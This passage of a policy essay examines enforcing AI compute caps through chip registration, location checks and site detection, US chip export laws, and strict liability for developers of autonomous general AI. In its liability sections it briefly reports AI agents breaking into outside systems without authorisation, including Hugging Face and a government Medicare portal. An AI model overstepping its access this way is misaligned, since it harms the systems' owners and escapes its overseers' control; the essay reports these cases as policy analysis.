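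AI systems that do research would weaken the ban further, because interviewing scientists does little to enforce it when programs do the work. There are already signs of this change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, added very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year before. The treaty lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that they aren't dangerous. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful successor. Once such a model exists, he says, governments must police how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which he considers much harder.

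Aguirre intends his 10<sup>27</sup> cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and leaves AGI mainly to liability and regulation. In Keep the Future Human, he calls compute a blunt tool and concedes that a limit, "unless it is quite low", is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or create acute risks. He also notes that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and that if the same happened with the most capable systems, a compute limit would not be useful for very long. Most estimates of the yearly reduction for language models are larger.

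Scher and colleagues do want to stop AGI, or at least any AGI that could automate AI research, and their cap is a thousand times lower. Even that may be too high to stop weaker kinds of AGI. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train by Aguirre's estimate, and he counted the chatbots of early 2025 as weak AGI. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen threefold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could do so today with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which the treaty would allow with approval. If it has fallen tenfold a year, about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would be enough, and the developer would not need approval.

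## Tracking and controlling AI chips

To enforce a compute cap, a government has to know who has the AI chips. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy in seconds. Chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten identify the points where the AI chip supply chain depends on only a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly enough, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that. TSMC also dominates the next step, joining the logic and memory in a single package, and no rival comes close to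 its scale or the proportion of its units that work.

Inspectors could therefore track every new AI chip by watching a small number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, and that governments could halt all production as a last resort. The roughly 20 million existing chips are a harder problem.

### Five controls between the factory and the training run

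Most plans for enforcing a cap combine several of the same five controls.

Registration begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and records its owner and destination in a register. The owner then has to report every sale or move. No worldwide register of chips exists. Dorsey (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that "we have no idea where they go". That is an exaggeration, since outside researchers have traced most chips to an owner, but they had to piece together public information because they had no register to consult.

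The next control is a check that the chip is where the register says. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. As long as the key stays inside the chip, nothing can make the chip seem closer than it is. A slow network can make it seem farther away, however, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the test and need a visit from an inspector. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is renting it.

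Location checks are the most advanced of the five. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law requiring them, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia already offers a location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it uses signal delays and other data from the server to assess whether a chip is at an authorised site. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*), or roughly one in two hundred of the world's AI chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

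A third control limits which chips may connect. During training, chips must constantly exchange their adjustments to the model's weights, so a large run needs fast links as well as many chips. In a "fixed set" design, the hardware lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a listed group of other chips. A set of 1,000 H100s would take decades to reach the highest caps but only a month to reach the lowest, so this control suits a high cap better than a low one. It would also become less effective as researchers learned to train models over slow connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their plan but concede that mechanisms that require hardware changes are the least ready for use.

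Metered licences work like prepaid electricity. The chip's built-in software (firmware) counts the work the chip does and stops it when the licence runs out, until the owner loads a new licence signed by the regulator. The owner can load it by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 performs about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a month, so ten thousand monthly licences permit about 10<sup>25</sup>. The regulator has to add up the licences because the firmware on a single chip cannot measure the total size of a run spread across many chips. James Petrie published a design in 2024, but no government has adopted such a system.

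The fifth control is inspection of declared training runs. The developer declares the model, the data and the amount of compute, and saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating a small sample takes little compute, and a developer who lied about part of the run could not know which part the inspector would choose. Yonadav Shavit described a scheme of this kind in 2023. Inspectors would need access to the developer's data and code, which are trade secrets, so several plans would replace some of the rerunning with cryptographic proofs that reveal less.

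| Control | What it establishes | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration at the factory | Who owns a chip and where it should be | Proposed |
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Software in use on a small share of chips; prototypes of stricter checks |
| Limits on connections | How many chips can train one model | Proposed |
| Metered licence | How much work a chip may do | Published design |
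| Inspection of declared runs | What a declared run computed | Proposed, with published methods |

### Finding chips outside the system

All five controls apply to chips that the authorities know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants an international agreement on AI, examined in July 2026 what happens with the others. They wanted to know which part of enforcement would fail first as dangerous models came to need less compute. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

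- preventing escape, which means making sure that no monitored site breaks the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the existing chips that are outside the system.

They expect the first to be solvable under almost any cap. Inspectors would have continuous access to each site, where they would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole building, which is crude but reliable. A lower cap would cost more to enforce because more sites would need monitoring, but each chip would be as easy to monitor as before.

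They also expect the second to be solvable because the supply chain is concentrated. A very low cap might eventually make small secret chip factories worthwhile, but these would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

The two researchers then checked which measures each of eight proposals contains. Four of the proposals are the plans with compute caps, by Aguirre, Miotti et al., Al Ramiah et al., and Scher et al. The other four study how states could verify an agreement and don't specify a cap.

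| Measure | Proposals that include it |
| --- | --- |
| *Preventing escape* | |
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Inspections at short notice of suspected sites | 6 of 8 |
| Limits on connections between chips | 5 of 8 |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 of 8 |
| Remote off switches | 4 of 8 |
| Metered offline licences | 3 of 8 |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 of 8 |
| *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* | |
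| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 of 8 |
| Inspection of chip factories | 3 of 8 |
| *Detecting hidden capacity* | |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 of 8 |
| Monitoring of electricity use | 5 of 8 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 of 8 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape and give less attention to the other two sub-problems. The gap is widest in two of the plans with caps, those of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, in which Koopmanschap and Barten find no method of locating hidden sites. Aguirre's is also the only one of the eight plans without on-site inspectors. It relies on hardware security features that most existing chips lack. Only Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities, although Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence about preventing escape on this measure.

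Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. The data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of them, though it looked only for the largest centres.

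To find a building, inspectors need some sign that distinguishes it from others. The signs fade quickly with size, which the researchers measure in H100-equivalents, the amount of hardware that can do the work of one H100:

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide that use at least this much power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
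| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The last column counts data centres of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Factories, hospitals and large shops with many refrigerators also use power around the clock, so electricity records aren't enough to identify AI data centres either. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undeclared sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but would be much less likely to find smaller ones.

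This figure assumes that the owner has made no effort to hide the site. According to the paper, a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Informants and intelligence agencies might find what satellites miss, but a site with fewer staff has fewer potential informants, and outsiders don't know what the agencies can do.

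The figure of 10,000 also rests on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. The smallest data centre this program can recognise could therefore be anywhere between about 3,200 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a better program might recognise smaller ones.

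The paper lists other limitations. It considers only whether enforcement is technically possible, though legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles may matter sooner. It leaves the details of each solution to other work, does not discuss how to respond to violations, and excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It also does not work out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. This last omission weakens the optimistic conclusions most, because the first two sub-problems look solvable assuming inspectors can enter every declared site and follow every chip from the factory, and a government that distrusts its rival may not let them.

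### How the height of a cap affects detection

The detection limit can be combined with the caps. An H100 at 40 percent of full speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, so

time to reach a cap = cap ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

| H100s at the site | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
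| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would exceed Scher and colleagues' cap in three days. It would take eight years to exceed Aguirre's, and its chips would be long out of date by then. A lower cap therefore restricts more capability but is harder to verify.

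To find every site that could exceed a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to look for sites with about 80,000 or more H100s. A site that size uses around 80 megawatts and is hard to miss, unless someone has gone to great trouble to hide it. The minimum size falls to about 800 H100s for a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> and about 80 for a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. From the outside, a building with 80 H100s looks like millions of other commercial buildings.

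This also limits what a low cap can achieve against a determined violator. Ten thousand H100s perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. If AGI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods and that requirement falls threefold a year, a hidden site of this size could begin a year-long run to train it about four years from now. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the run could begin in about two years. A fully enforced cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would delay AGI by about eight years in the first case and four in the second. One undetected site of 10,000 chips would thus cut the delay roughly in half, and lowering the cap further would not prevent this.

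The violator in this calculation would probably be a state. Most companies would obey the law, since their staff could reveal a violation, their investors read the accounts, and they have a great deal to lose. A hidden site would also need skilled researchers and, if controls on new chips worked, could not replace worn-out hardware. So a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> might still hold back almost everybody for longer than the calculation suggests. But its supporters worry about a single dangerous system, and stopping almost everybody may not prevent one.

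Better hardware makes detection harder in another way. A satellite can recognise the cooling for about 10 megawatts, however powerful the chips inside are. If chips became three times as efficient, a site of that size would have the computing power of 30,000 H100s and reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a day.

### Chip law in 2026

The United States already controls AI chips by law, but its aim is to keep them from rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has expanded its export controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly against China. Until this autumn the rules had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import the chips could often rent them in another country. BIS (2026) said its latest rule, in force since 19 November, was meant to stop this.

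According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips anywhere in the world now need a licence if the exporter or seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 H100s, which could perform roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, the same amount as the cap in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan. Data centres that already supplied more than the 12 million threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

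The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears diversion, though buyers headquartered in the US are largely exempt. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that also controlled exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that scheme. The US has therefore tightened controls on particular countries and ended its attempt at a general system.

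Congress may soon add to these export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, including those of ASML. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

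The last of these comes closest to the controls that a cap would need. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill allows for inspections of facilities, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's engineers privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

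Whether the Chip Security Act would work depends on which method the Commerce Department chose. The version a House committee passed in March lets the department rely on "periodic" audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, sensibly argues that inspectors should come at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It would also need more staff. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has such limited resources that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible. At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with the company's chips into China.

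None of these laws would limit how many chips an American company uses in the United States or what it trains on them. The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export to a foreign country or move within one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". Export controls may help American companies train AI, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to buyers at home.

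The laws could still provide some of the tools needed to enforce a cap. If Nvidia builds location checks into its chips for export, a later law could require them in domestic chips at little extra cost. Lawmakers have been much less willing to accept controls that can stop a chip from working. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft of the Chip Security Act contained no off switch, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off decisions on limiting performance until after a study. Metered licences are a way of disabling chips, so Aguirre's plan would need Congress to accept a kind of control that this draft left out.

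### Surveillance and central control

The best-known argument against this approach comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build it and bans on publishing weights. They argue that nonproliferation is impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. In their view, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the restrictions, and monitoring data centres would become less practical as training became cheaper.

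They also think nonproliferation creates dangers of its own. If only a few companies may build powerful models, those companies gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one model affects every product that depends on it. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will also be badly prepared when a model's weights leak or a rival catches up. They would rather make society resilient to widely available, capable AI, for instance by strengthening computer security and other defences against misuse.

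The objection about enforcement applies to every cap, but the objection about power applies less to a cap than to plans that reserve the most advanced work for one approved body, as Miotti and colleagues propose. Export controls and licences allow some to have powerful AI and deny it to others, whereas a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would apply to OpenAI and a start-up alike, and in practice would restrict OpenAI more. It could even reduce concentration, since the largest companies could no longer use their extra chips to train larger models.

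Metered licences and off switches would let whoever holds the key that signs the licences stop the chips, including those in another country's hospitals and banks. Someone who stole the key or found a flaw in the firmware might be able to do the same. According to CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act required the Commerce Department to make sure that the mechanisms did not introduce weaknesses attackers could exploit. Foreign governments would also have a reason to develop chips without the American controls. That would take many years, but each success would make the supply chain less concentrated, and the controls depend on that concentration.

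Aguirre responds to concerns about surveillance by arguing that the limits would cover only a few large companies, and that universities, most businesses and people with ordinary computers would notice nothing. He is right at the level he proposes for the cap, because very few organisations have 80,000 H100s to devote to one training run. The limits would also be far less intrusive than many regulations people accept, such as the monitoring of bank transfers.

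Aguirre's reply is less convincing for the lower thresholds. His own reporting requirements begin at around a thousand H100s, which draw about 1 megawatt, and between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use at least that much power. Most of them hold no AI chips, but an inspector looking for undeclared chips could not tell this from outside. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which would fit in a cupboard. As governments lowered the cap, the search would spread to smaller sites, and the regime would resemble the one that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

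## Strict liability for autonomous general systems

Aguirre relies mainly on liability to deal with the dangerous systems that a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would still allow. A legislature would change who pays for harm, and companies would then decide for themselves which risks are worth taking. Aguirre hopes they will "simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it safe and controllable.

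### Fault, strict liability and dangerous activities

In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove fault, usually negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If a developer tested its model as thoroughly as a reasonable company would, it owes nothing when the model injures someone. Under strict liability, the developer is liable for the injury even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to prove negligence.

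Strict liability affects whether companies take on a project as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose a project would earn $3 billion and has an expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) of $10 billion, which $1 billion of safety work would cut to $4 billion. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays for the safety work, owes nothing more and keeps $2 billion, while the public bears the remaining $4 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the safety work and expected damages total $5 billion, more than the project would earn, so the developer drops it. The legal economist Steven Shavell set out this difference in 1980, and it is the main reason to think that strict liability could stop AGI when negligence law could not. Desai makes a related argument about fairness in *‘Strict liability’*, that the companies seeking fortunes from AI should bear the risk rather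 than the public.

American courts already apply a kind of strict liability to products, but the victim must show that the product was defective. If the complaint is about the design, many courts also require proof that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product.

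Victims of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, need not show a defect. To qualify under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Lawyers could argue both conditions either way for general AI. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger that AI agents pose to third parties. But a court might follow a 1990 federal appeals decision that refused to treat shipping a toxic chemical through Chicago as abnormally dangerous, because ordinary care would have prevented the spill. As for common use, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models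 Gone Rogue* that banks, retailers and airlines are all adopting AI agents, though only a few companies train the models behind them. Aguirre wants to settle the question by statute rather than leave it to judges. The statute would declare that creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system is abnormally dangerous.

He would also make the liability "joint and several". If a court finds that a developer, a business using its agent and the maker of a software tool together caused $100 million of harm, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays has to recover the others' shares. The Future of Life Institute says that leading developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. Joint and several liability would help because the victim could go straight to the developer. The developer might still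 be able to recover the money from the smaller company under the contract, if that company could pay.

### Aguirre's regime and its safe harbours

An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for those who train or operate a system that combines the three properties, covering any harm it does. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The law would also specify when a judge may order a company to stop developing a system. Aguirre wants personal liability because he expects lawsuits against these companies to take years and end in fines too small to matter to them.

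Aguirre expects companies to hold back because their leaders could be held personally liable, but under the appendix executives face that risk only if they behave very badly. An executive who followed the industry's usual safety practices and still built AGI would probably not be liable.

A developer could avoid strict liability through any one of five safe harbours:

| Safe harbour | Condition | Example |
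| --- | --- | --- |
| Small in compute | Below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | GPT-4, by Aguirre's estimate of its training |
| Weak | Roughly, below human expert level at its intended tasks | A limited personal assistant |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks that it is designed and trained for | A self-driving car |
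| Passive | Very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification | A system that only answers questions |
| Shown to be safe | A proof of safety, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm | So far, only short programs with simple properties |

A developer can qualify for the compute safe harbour with credible estimates. To qualify for the others, it must prepare a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and have it approved by a government agency or an auditor the agency has accredited. A developer that qualifies returns to ordinary fault-based liability, so it is still liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that offer more protection, giving companies immunity in exchange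 for outside audits and disclosure.

The leading models of late 2026 probably have all three properties already. Aguirre counted GPT-4 as general and o3 as matching human experts, and developers have since added autonomy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 OpenAI agents running an unreleased model broke into the secure systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aguirre's regime would therefore apply to existing systems as well as to full AGI.

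The compute harbour, however, has the same weakness as a compute cap. If AGI would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods and the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over four years, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. From then on, a developer could build AGI and avoid strict liability by submitting an estimate of its compute, however autonomous and capable the system was. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and would face all the difficulties of lowering a cap.

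The safe harbour for "narrow" systems is a scope rule, close to what the ethics critics propose. Like Gebru and Torres, who call for well-scoped systems, Aguirre would judge a system by whether its makers decided what it was for. The main difference is that Aguirre would still let a company build an unscoped system below the compute cap if it accepted the liability and, under his separate risk tiers, obtained approval.

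Aguirre's test is also hard to pass by relabelling a product, because it depends on how the developer designed and trained the system. A general chatbot sold only for tax advice would fail, since its training gave it thousands of other abilities. But the test would also exclude some of the tools he wants companies to build. He suggests, for example, that a developer under a compute cap might use half its compute budget on a general model and the other half to train that model to superhuman ability in a narrower field. That model would have near-human general intelligence, so its range of tasks would hardly be fixed and limited. He notes that even self-driving cars need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough.

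The "passive" safe harbour would also help little with capable general models, because developers can easily turn them into agents. Perhaps only a small compute budget or a guarantee of safety would protect the developer of a strong general assistant, and nobody can yet guarantee that a large neural network is safe.

### What the threat of damages costs a developer

Strict liability deters a company properly only if the company can pay. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm and *W* everything the company is worth, then

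expected cost to the company = *p* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

A 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $100 billion to the world. But a company can lose at most what it is worth. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. For a company worth that much, the expected cost is $17.5 billion, and the other $82.5 billion falls on everybody else. If safety work costing $30 billion would remove the danger, the public would want the company to do it, but the company would save money by taking the risk.

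People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, engage too much in dangerous activities and have less reason to buy insurance. Shavell named this "the judgment proof problem" in 1986.

Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, its size no longer matters. A $10 trillion disaster and a $100 trillion one cost the company the same. The threat can therefore never cost more than the fraction *p* of the company's own value, which AGI would presumably increase. A company that cared only about its expected value would build AGI if the increase were large enough to make up for the chance of ruin:

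| Chance that AGI ruins the company | Smallest increase in value that justifies the gamble |
| --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 11 percent |
| 25 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent |

Aguirre describes the reward for building AGI as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. A company that believed this would build AGI even if it thought it was as likely to be ruined as to succeed. Directors may be more cautious because their own jobs and reputations are at stake, but shareholders who own many other companies have less reason to be.

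The table assumes that every victim sues successfully and at once. If the company expects to pay ten years later and discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the $17.5 billion shrinks to $6.7 billion. If it also thinks the victims have only an even chance of winning, the figure falls to $3.4 billion. A start-up worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so the same 1 percent risk has an expected cost of at most $100 million. Liability could therefore push the most dangerous work towards the companies least able to pay damages.

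None of this applies to harms that a company can afford. A 10 percent chance that a rogue agent causes $5 billion in damage costs a large developer the full $500 million in expectation, and the developer will spend up to that amount to avoid it. Strict liability would probably make companies more careful with the agents they already sell, even if it could not stop them from building AGI.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

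One remedy is to require companies to have insurance before they train or run dangerous systems. The company then pays for the risk in advance through its premium, and the insurer has a reason to inspect its work. American nuclear plants operate under such a scheme. Their owners insure each site for about $500 million and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a legal limit of roughly $16 billion in total.

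Insurers could not cover a $10 trillion disaster. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurance companies, had less than $1 trillion of combined capital in 2025. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one faulty model could produce claims from all its users at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

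The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends on how much cover the law requires. If it requires $20 billion, developers can probably buy it, but most of the judgment-proof problem remains. If it requires $10 trillion before training begins, no insurer can sell the policy, so nobody may lawfully train the model. Compulsory insurance would then stop AGI by acting as a ban, and legislators who wanted a ban could pass one more openly.

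Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed a different remedy in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He argued that if damages cannot be collected after a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages beforehand, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. These would be added to compensation for the actual harm and would not require the proof of malice or recklessness that courts normally demand.

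In simplified form, a court would divide the expected harm that the company will never have to pay for by the expected number of near misses:

punitive damages per near miss = uncovered expected harm ÷ expected number of near misses

In the example above, the uncovered harm is $82.5 billion. With a 10 percent chance of one near miss, the court would award $825 billion, which the company could pay. If the chance were below about 5 percent, the award would exceed the company's value and the original problem would return. With ten near misses expected, the court would award $8.25 billion for each.

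The idea looks more practical than it did in 2024 because near misses have become common. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Law & AI lists a break-in by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government Medicare portal, four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during testing. If each had cost the developer several billion dollars, AI companies would surely have changed how they test models and might have delayed some models.

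But a jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that has never happened. Expert estimates of these differ by far more than a factor of ten, and a tenfold difference in the probability changes the award tenfold. Large awards also face a constitutional obstacle. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a hacked company had lost $10 million, an award of $8.25 billion would be 825 times its loss. A legislature might avoid the limit by setting a fixed penalty for each type of incident, but this would amount to regulation, because officials would be choosing the penalties.

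### Harms that victims cannot prove or sue over

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. This is valuable because the evidence about design, training and safety choices is held inside developers' laboratories, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out in support of a model bill on strict liability. The victim still has to show that the system caused the harm. If an agent hacks into a bank, the computer logs may be enough to show this. But if a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, the developer can argue that the model supplied one step among many, that textbooks or another company's model could have supplied it too, and that the terrorist's crime was the real cause.

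Some of the harms Aguirre fears, such as unemployment and concentration of power, are not legal wrongs, so a company could cause them without owing any damages. A clerk who loses a job to a cheaper machine cannot normally sue its maker, and neither can citizens who think that a few companies have become too powerful.

At the other extreme, if an AI system killed everyone or took control of governments, no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. Liability adds no deterrent against such harms, because the developer's owners and staff would lose everything along with everybody else. Those who take the danger seriously do so without the law, and the threat of damages won't influence those who don't believe in it.

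### What lawsuits have changed so far

Chatbots have produced the most important test cases. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's AI companions. In 2025 the court let her product liability claim go forward, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* treats this as a sign that courts are beginning to regard AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. As of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in any of the chatbot cases, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025).

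Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

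Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of several young users, but nobody has shown that the suits caused the bankruptcy. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3 percent of the earlier valuation and would leave little for victims if they have to share it with other creditors. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale usually take the business free of most old claims. The company says its service will continue, without the accounts and data of users under 18.

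These cases seem to have influenced how companies offer their products. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the parents of a teenager who had died sued it. OpenAI came closest to changing the models themselves in February 2026, when it removed GPT-4o, which featured in many of the complaints, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that few people still used GPT-4o, and the company had already replaced it with more capable models. No lawsuit over a chatbot's behaviour is known to have made a company abandon a training run or build a less general model.

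The plaintiffs object to what a chatbot told a vulnerable person, so a company can respond with age checks, warnings and better training. Nobody has yet asked a court to find that building a general model was itself wrongful.

### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law will keep AI safe. Aguirre's plan also assumes that developers are already liable for the damage they cause and that a statute need only clarify the rules for the most dangerous systems.

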